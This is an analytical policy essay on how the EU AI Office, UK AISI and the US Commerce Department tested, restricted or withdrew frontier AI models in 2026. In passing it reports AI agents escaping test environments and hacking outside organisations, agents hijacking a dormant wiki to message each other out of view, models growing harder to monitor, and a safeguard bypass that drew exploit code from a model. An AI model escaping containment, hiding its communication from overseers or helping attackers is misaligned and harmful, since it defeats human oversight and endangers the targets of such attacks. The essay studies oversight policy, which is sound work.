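Article 19 gives the AI Office two weeks to process a complete alert. The office may ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the office may ask, so an unwelcome alert could easily stall at this stage. The office can also close the alert.

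Suppose instead that the Commission decides to evaluate Model X. It must first consult the AI Board, whose opinion does not bind it. The Commission then orders the developer to provide access under a second set of rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the computers that run it and everything the company's own employees can use. The developer may have to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call, though the developer may object that they are not independent.

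The evaluation itself has no deadline. If it confirms the danger, the Commission can discuss remedies with the developer, which might offer to block hacking requests and monitor suspicious accounts. The Commission can make such commitments binding and end the matter. If talks fail, it can request those measures or ask the developer to withdraw the model. A refusal could lead to a fine, but the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

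A fairly smooth case might look like this:

| Day | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rapporteur requests the test results | None |
| 14 | The AI Office agrees | Two weeks, by law |
| 35 | The developer delivers them | Set by the Commission; three weeks assumed |
| 49 | The panel votes for an alert | None; two weeks assumed |
| 63 | The AI Office decides to evaluate | Two weeks, by law |
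| 84 | Evaluators get access | Set by the Commission; three weeks assumed |
| 126 | The evaluation ends | None; six weeks assumed |

The law fixes only 28 of these 126 days. The rest depend on how quickly the Commission, the developer and the experts choose to work.

Under the July 2026 rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act. These measures can keep a model off the market. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Commission created it in a regulation whose stated purpose is to settle procedural details.

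The alert would be harder to use if Model X had not yet been released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the panel had no right to issue an alert about an unreleased model, even one that had already caused harm outside the company.

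### The first months of enforcement

That problem soon became real. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

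Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, the first regulatory move under the act. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it had left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This fits the Commission's preference for compliance dialogues as its first tool, stated in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

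In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki and using it to exchange messages. The incident happened in the spring, and the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met that requirement.

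By early December 2026, no qualified alert was public, and the Commission had announced no formal model evaluations, withdrawals or fines under these powers. The panel may have issued an alert privately. Its regulation requires opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets, but this requirement does not mention alerts.

The panel had little time to issue one. The Commission closed its call for experts in September 2025 but appointed them only on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped control. It then contributed questions for new information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment,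 whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

This is the panel's clearest known effect on enforcement, and it did not require an alert. The size of the effect is uncertain because the Commission has not published the panel's questions alongside its own. As Uuk notes, the requests also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject on 9 October, which suggests influence, but officials could have picked it up from the news. Drafts of the requests from before and after the meeting would show whether the panel's discussion changed them.

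Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is still in dispute. Virkkunen said on the day of the special meeting that the existing rules were adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as raising the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission can still ask about the two companies' general safety practices and the models they already sell. But a fine for an unreleased model would probably lead to a court case over which models the act covers.

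Others complained that enforcement was too slow and understaffed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune reported in July that the office was expanding, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about their own models, since the strictest rules depend heavily on what developers report.

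Formal powers may already have changed how developers respond. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, for months before the company agreed in June. Before that agreement, the IAPP reported, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure access "if needed" once its powers began in August. Anthropic may have agreed partly because it would soon have had little choice, though it had other reasons to want good relations with European governments.

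The AI Office's workload grew just before enforcement started. The digital omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the office exclusive authority over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and over many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The package also gave it new investigatory powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Some duties for high-risk systems were postponed, but not those for general-purpose models, as Steptoe explains. The panel's formal role did not grow with the office's, because alerts still concern only general-purpose models.

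### Why scientists got a legal role in the EU

Timing helped the supporters of an expert panel. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, without separate rules for general-purpose models. When these models became famous in late 2022, legislators were still negotiating and could add new articles to a bill that was already likely to pass. Few officials understood the technology well, which gave legislators a reason to bring in scientists. In most other countries, supporters of such a panel would have needed to start a new law.

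The EU also had an enforcer in the Commission, which had fined large companies under competition law for decades and had recently begun supervising big online platforms. Legislators could therefore send the panel's alerts to an institution that already had investigators, lawyers and a record of taking on American technology companies. The FDA's advisory committees benefit from a similar arrangement.

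A third explanation is that Europe has few developers of the most advanced models, so strict rules mostly burden foreign companies. The negotiations offer some support for this. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a prominent start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that the rules might have hurt. If Europe had been home to OpenAI or Google, their opposition might have succeeded.

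South Korea passed an AI law at about the same time as the EU and already had a ministry that could investigate and fine companies, but it gave its experts no power to trigger an investigation of a model. It also has more developers to protect relative to its size. This suggests that a new law and an existing enforcer were not enough to produce a power like the EU's alert, although one country is weak evidence, and South Korea, which has a presidential system, also differs from the EU in many other ways.

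Having few developers makes enforcement harder in one respect, because the companies most likely to face an alert are American and the US government can retaliate on their behalf. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, according to The Next Web. The Commission also handles the EU's trade policy, so it has to weigh an alert about an American model against the risk of a trade dispute.

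### Can the panel overcome the Commission's discretion?

A critic could say that the panel is an ordinary advisory body with an unusually formal way to submit alerts. The Commission chooses the panel's members, appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation, decides whether to renew members' terms and controls their access to companies' documents. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The office can also close an alert after the panel submits it.

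The panel's expertise makes it somewhat harder to ignore. The AI Office has 36 people to evaluate models from dozens of developers and cannot investigate everything, so it will probably rely on the panel for some judgments, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. The office may also need panel members to carry out evaluations. If 31 independent scientists warned about a model, officials would take a risk by ignoring them, because the model might later cause serious harm.

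That risk depends on whether anyone would find out about the warning. The panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, and the AI Office must inform the AI Board before it acts on an alert but not when it closes one, so national governments might never learn that the panel had issued an alert. Britain's Climate Change Committee is in a stronger position here because ministers must respond to its progress reports in Parliament.

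The panel regulation is also oddly inconsistent about when the AI Office must give reasons. The Office must explain itself when it refuses to request documents for the panel or turns down a national regulator that wants the panel's help, but not when it closes an alert, although that decision matters more. The Commission could add that duty by amending its own regulation, with trade secrets removed from any published explanation. Abolishing the alert would be much harder, since Article 90 is part of the AI Act and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change it.

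## Safety institutes that test models by agreement

UK AISI, the British institute, tests unreleased models only when their developers agree. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot fine a developer that refuses to show it a model, so it stands at level 1 on the six-level scale. Ministers still give its findings more attention than governments give most advisory councils. In November 2026 the prime minister read parts of a letter from its directors aloud to a committee of MPs and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI the same day.

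### From a taskforce to an institute

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. They told him that the pace of AI progress surprised even them, he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of a new government AI taskforce. He found a single AI researcher working for the science department. A year later, according to the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, he had over 30 technical researchers and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By October 2026 the team had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

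Sunak announced at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it the mission of helping the country avoid being surprised by rapid advances in AI and stated that it was not a regulator. Parliament passed no act to create the institute, which is a research unit inside a government department, so a minister can change its task or name by announcement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. In his letter on the change, Kyle still counted both the models themselves and criminals who might misuse them as possible sources of danger.

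Governments and companies agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before release, but companies faced no penalty for refusing. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, which was the only sanction it could propose.

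Most leading developers have cooperated since, and they have practical reasons to do so. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no company has. The testing is free, and it lets a company tell customers and politicians that outsiders have examined its model. A developer may also hope that cooperating will persuade ministers that they do not need a law, though this motive weakens if ministers make it clear that no law is coming.

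### How a test by agreement works

The agreements that let safety institutes test models are usually memorandums of understanding, which describe how two parties intend to work together but give neither a right it can enforce. The most important practical question is what the testers will receive, because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on what they are given.

| What the developer provides | What testers can find out | Why the developer may hesitate |
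|---|---|---|
| The model as customers will get it | Whether ordinary users can obtain dangerous help | Launch plans may leak |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do once somebody has broken its safeguards | A more dangerous version leaves the company's control |
| The design and internal records of the safeguards | Where the safeguards are weakest | A leak would help attackers |
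| The model's weights | How the model behaves after others modify it | Theft would cost the company its main asset |

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave UK AISI and the US center deep access to their systems, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. OpenAI reported that September that it had given the British testers prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of models with safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the model that monitored for misuse. A company would be unlikely to share such material with anyone it expected to face in court.

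The testers then report their findings to the developer, usually in private. OpenAI reported that the US center discovered two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This shows what cooperation can achieve, although OpenAI chose which examples to publish and had a strong incentive to fix flaws that would have embarrassed it.

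Timing is harder to settle. If testers receive a model early, they may test a different version from the one customers get. If they receive it a few days before launch, they can still find problems, but the developer has already scheduled its announcement and has little time to fix them. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can launch on schedule even if testing is unfinished.

The public learns only part of the results. The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. Some publications therefore pool results from many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, compares AI performance on chemistry and biology tasks with that of experts with doctorates. Legislators can use the report to see how fast the technology is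 advancing, but a hospital choosing between two products would learn little about which is safer.

Companies can also limit what outside evaluators reveal. At a hearing on 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions protect real secrets, but readers cannot tell these from ones that hide bad news. An evaluator who depends on the company for access to the next model also has little incentive to complain.

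### The US agreements and Australia's institute

The US institute signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST, which housed the institute, the agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, joint research, and feedback on possible safety improvements. UK AISI would help with the feedback. These signed bilateral agreements were firmer than the general understanding reached at Bletchley. But they did not let the US institute delay a launch, and they changed when a new administration remade the institute in 2025.

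The two governments' institutes tested their first model together that autumn, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. In most of the US institute's safeguard tests, the testers got the model to give answers it should have refused. The institutes published the results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and warned that the testers had limited time and resources. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 model followed that December, also after the model's release.

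The case shows that a poor result required little of anyone. Other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses at the time, and the model was far less capable than those of 2026, so releasing it may well have been reasonable. But Anthropic made that judgment alone, and it had no duty to get an official's agreement or explain itself.

Australia joined late, announcing its AI safety institute in November 2025. It has no developer of frontier models but has a stake in how they behave. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), news outlets reported in autumn 2026 that AI agents from US companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

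A new institute can borrow much of what it needs. Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed an agreement for the UK and Australian institutes to work together, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and several other national institutes already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

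Institutes can share testing methods more easily than access to models. An agreement between the UK and Australia does not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to show Australia anything, and British testers who have promised a developer confidentiality cannot freely share their findings. Australia's institute needs its own arrangements with the developers, and it has less to offer them than the British had in 2023, since UK AISI and the US center already test their models.

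### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a visible effect on the British government within days. The testers saw continued improvement over earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They saw a larger jump on simulated multi-step attacks, in which the model must get into a network and work its way through it. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

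On 15 April, ministers Liz Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned British business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could increasingly do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connected the letter with UK AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacks than any model the institute had tested before. Kendall, then technology secretary, said the evaluation had made many countries "extremely interested" in working with Britain, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

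Anthropic had already decided to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills, so UK AISI's evaluation did not cause that restriction. Ministers might also have written to businesses without UK AISI, since Anthropic's announcement was alarming enough. But they would have had to rely on a company that benefits when people believe its product is powerful. UK AISI could tell them that Anthropic's claim about the model was broadly true. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior who lacks information needs this kind of help, and in Britain it came from civil servants with no power over the company.

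Officials valued early access to models. In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and its successor Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026

Eight months later, two OpenAI models defeated the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built, a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. The institute described the test on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range imitated a company with hardened systems, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models compromised it without help in every completed run and did original security research in the process. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra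 was $168.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, whereas an ordinary customer would first have to get past OpenAI's. Nobody was defending the network, and a real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. These conditions don't account for the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, though, and the price matters because many people can afford $168.

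OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and UK AISI judged that the result supported that rating. The rating did not change, and the models stayed available to people outside OpenAI, who had been using them for weeks. The evaluation gave independent support to a developer's assessment of its own product, which is useful to a government that has no other way to check. This was the easy case, though, because UK AISI and OpenAI agreed.

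The difficult case is when a developer rates a model as safe but UK AISI's testers think it is dangerous. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone acts in such a case. The testers could warn ministers, who could ask the company to wait, but the company could still release the model. No such dispute has become public, which may mean that developers usually listen or that both sides keep their disagreements private.

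### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026, UK AISI lost early access to the models it most wanted to test. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and described it as standing policy for every new frontier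 model. If so, the policy had not been applied consistently, since the minister had reported in June that early access had been given to Mythos and Fable.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

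Seventeen days is a long time when companies release models every few weeks. By the time access returned, customers had been using the September models for almost three weeks, so British testers could still study them but could no longer influence their release. The episode also showed that another government could interrupt access even when companies were willing to cooperate. The obstacle in 2024 had been a reluctant company, but in 2026 two companies with a record of cooperation stopped giving access because the White House asked them to. It was only a request, but US developers depend on the US government for contracts, export permissions and goodwill, and Britain had no comparable leverage.

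Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, with a national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. They also suggest that it do more research on how to verify developers' claims. This work would give the institute a role when developers deny it access, but ministers would still not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

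### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Kyle said after the election that Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI. But the government kept postponing the legislation and never put a bill before Parliament.

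By 2026 ministers had largely stopped defending the promise. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that UK AISI's role was to build evidence and inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At Labour's autumn conference he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the data centres to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

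Breese asked lawyers about the copyright argument. John Buyers, of the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating it, because the risk that owners will sue a developer for copying their works without permission is not the same as a ban on training. The argument also misses the main problem, which is that Britons mostly use models that companies trained in the United States or China. A rule about training in Britain does nothing to make those models safe.

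Others had begun to press for legislation. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for a dedicated AI regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm. The institute praised UK AISI's technical ability but found it "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a new oversight body "with teeth", according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

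The government answered in October with measures that mostly concerned the potential victims of AI accidents and attacks, and none of them gave UK AISI a right to see a model. The government said it would consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules so that hospitals, utilities and other essential services would be better prepared for AI that escapes human control. It would also examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and he asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

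In the same speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He explained that earlier laws against child labour had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and concluded that government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. He is right, but the comparison works against his own policy. The 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while UK AISI, which has far more expertise than they had, can test models only when developers agree.

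### *Guardrails for growth* and the letter of 29 November

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Byrne, listed ten gaps in the British approach to AI safety. Four of them bear directly on what UK AISI can do:

| Gap the committee identified | Government's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to get access to models | Access remains voluntary |
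| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | A principle that Burnham wants other countries to adopt |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Under study since October; Burnham also wants developers to report quickly |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers ask developers to hold back unsafe systems |

The committee wanted new laws to work alongside digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a duty on developers to prevent harm. It called UK AISI's work invaluable, but insisted that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable. This suggests that it did not want technical staff to decide alone.

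Eleven days later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. Their main conclusion was that, if nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, though they described themselves as highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

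Burnham quoted two passages to MPs on 30 November and published the letter that afternoon. He set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. UK AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

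Few advisers ever get such a response, but the letter was probably not the only cause. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter, and he told the MPs that some people in the industry had been asking for intervention. He probably knew roughly what he would announce when the letter arrived. Reading it aloud looks partly like what Boswell calls substantiating use, in which a politician cites experts to support a position he already holds. But UK AISI had also briefed him in the preceding days, and may have helped form that position in conversations that left no public record. Drafts of his statement from before those briefings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

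Little changed for the companies. Burnham asked them to be transparent and responsible and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they could still decline.

### Should the testers have power?

ControlAI proposes turning UK AISI into an independent regulator with authority to oversee frontier models and enforce safety standards. The people who discover a danger could then act on it themselves, and Britain would not need to recruit a second group of scarce experts. Acting quickly matters a lot when a model's abilities can grow as much as they did between April and December 2026.

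Opponents of giving UK AISI regulatory powers fear that developers would stop being frank. A company can now show UK AISI an unfinished safeguard and ask for help in breaking it. If the same officials could fine the company or block its product, its lawyers would want to read everything first and would send only what the law required. The testers would have a right to test more models but would understand each one less well. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommends making UK AISI an independent public body but not a regulator. That would protect it from ministers without changing its relationship with developers.

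American aviation offers some evidence for this fear. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report near misses, but many distrusted it because it could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names. Pilots and others have since sent in more than a million reports. However, an AI company weighing a fine against its profits has different incentives from a pilot who fears for their career. NASA's scheme also worked alongside a strong regulator, since the FAA kept all its powers to inspect and punish.

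Drug regulation is a counterexample, since companies give the FDA their trial data even though it can reject their products. A regulator with enforcement power can therefore get information when the law specifies exactly what companies must submit. This works less well for dangers that nobody thought to include in the requirements, which new AI models tend to create.

A milder law could give UK AISI only the right to examine models before release, and penalize companies for refusing access but not for bad results. This would raise the institute to level 3. Companies would have less to fear than under ControlAI's plan, and a developer that received a request like the one in September 2026 could answer that British law required it to share the model. Companies might still become less frank, because the law would require them to give access to a model but not to explain it.

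The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes keeping testing apart from enforcement by creating a separate regulator. UK AISI could go on helping developers in private, while the regulator would set conditions and take the blame for unpopular decisions. This also fits the Commons committee's view that accountable people should decide how much risk is acceptable. The difficulty is deciding how much the testers should tell the regulator. Developers will treat both bodies as one if the testers share everything, but if they share nothing, the regulator must hire its own experts and repeat the tests. UK AISI might also have to hire experts if it lost its best staff to the regulator.

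Legislators could settle this with a threshold. UK AISI would keep ordinary weaknesses confidential while the developer fixed them, but would have to tell the regulator about any model that could cause severe harm. The regulator would then have a few days to act or explain why not. The arrangement resembles the EU's qualified alert and would put UK AISI at level 4 without giving it any power to punish. Developers would argue about where the threshold lay, and they would most like to hide the most dangerous findings. Some loss of candour from them may be worth accepting, though, because those are the findings a government most needs.

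Ministers have so far preferred to keep access voluntary. The case for this rests as much on Britain's limited leverage as on candour. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British regulator could at most bar them from the British market. A company might accept that, or delay its British launch, and UK AISI would then see its model late or not at all. Narayan also points out that anyone can download open models from abroad. Yet voluntary access has similar weaknesses. It failed in September even though no British law had provoked the companies, and a developer with something to hide can be the first to leave. Britain is also a large enough market that a company would hesitate to leave it.

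Voluntary testing requires testers to work closely with companies. This is a risk, because testers who need a company's goodwill, and may later want to work there, have reasons to avoid criticising its products. In her September letter, Onwurah questioned how Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, could remain chair of the government research agency ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Her question was about ARIA, and it does not show that anyone has softened a test.

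A simple formula shows what the two sides would have to agree on. The chance that testing leads a developer to fix a serious flaw before release is

P = a × d × f

where a is the chance that testers get the model in time, d is the chance that they then find the flaw, and f is the chance that the developer fixes it once told. Suppose that under voluntary access a = 0.8, d = 0.7 and f = 0.8. Testing then leads to a fix 45% of the time. Suppose a law raised a and f to 1 but made developers less open, so that d fell. The law would still do better as long as d stayed above 0.45, so testers could lose about a third of their ability to find flaws before the public was worse off. If voluntary access already worked nearly perfectly, with a and f both at 0.95, the voluntary figure would be 63%, and a loss of candour of just under a tenth would cancel the benefit of the law.

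These numbers are invented, and a real law would not raise a or f to 1. But the example shows that candour alone cannot decide the question. The refusals of 2024 and the interruption of 2026 suggest that a is well below 1. Outsiders know much less about f, because UK AISI does not publish a list of the flaws it reports and when developers fixed them. It could release yearly totals without naming a company or describing a flaw.

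Europe may soon provide evidence on whether legal powers make developers less open with testers, because the AI Office and UK AISI want to examine many of the same models. If developers give UK AISI early prototypes and frank answers but give the AI Office only what it can legally compel, the fear that enforcement discourages openness will look justified. If both bodies receive much the same, the strongest reason for keeping UK AISI without legal powers will no longer hold.

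## Who can stop a model's release

UK AISI can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop the launch. Stopping a launch requires a veto point, a step at which one body can block the decision. The European Commission has a veto point because it can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market. The United States had no law written for blocking models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and two Anthropic models went offline for almost three weeks.

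### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The US government, UK AISI and private testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times without hearing an objection.

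Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

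At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. The company did not comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, sent a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

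The department's veto therefore depended partly on the developer being unable to verify its users' nationality. A developer that could do so could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans.

### A familiar tool used in a new way

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. It lets the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department had used such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

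Using one against a live AI service was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identify several weaknesses in the legal argument:

- Somebody who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export.
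- The regulation on military intelligence concerns certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.
- Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

The department's best reply is that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because somebody can copy some of the model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay points out that BIS does not count it as an export when a foreigner in the United States receives a program's object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

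One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the directive was lawful.

### How the controls ended

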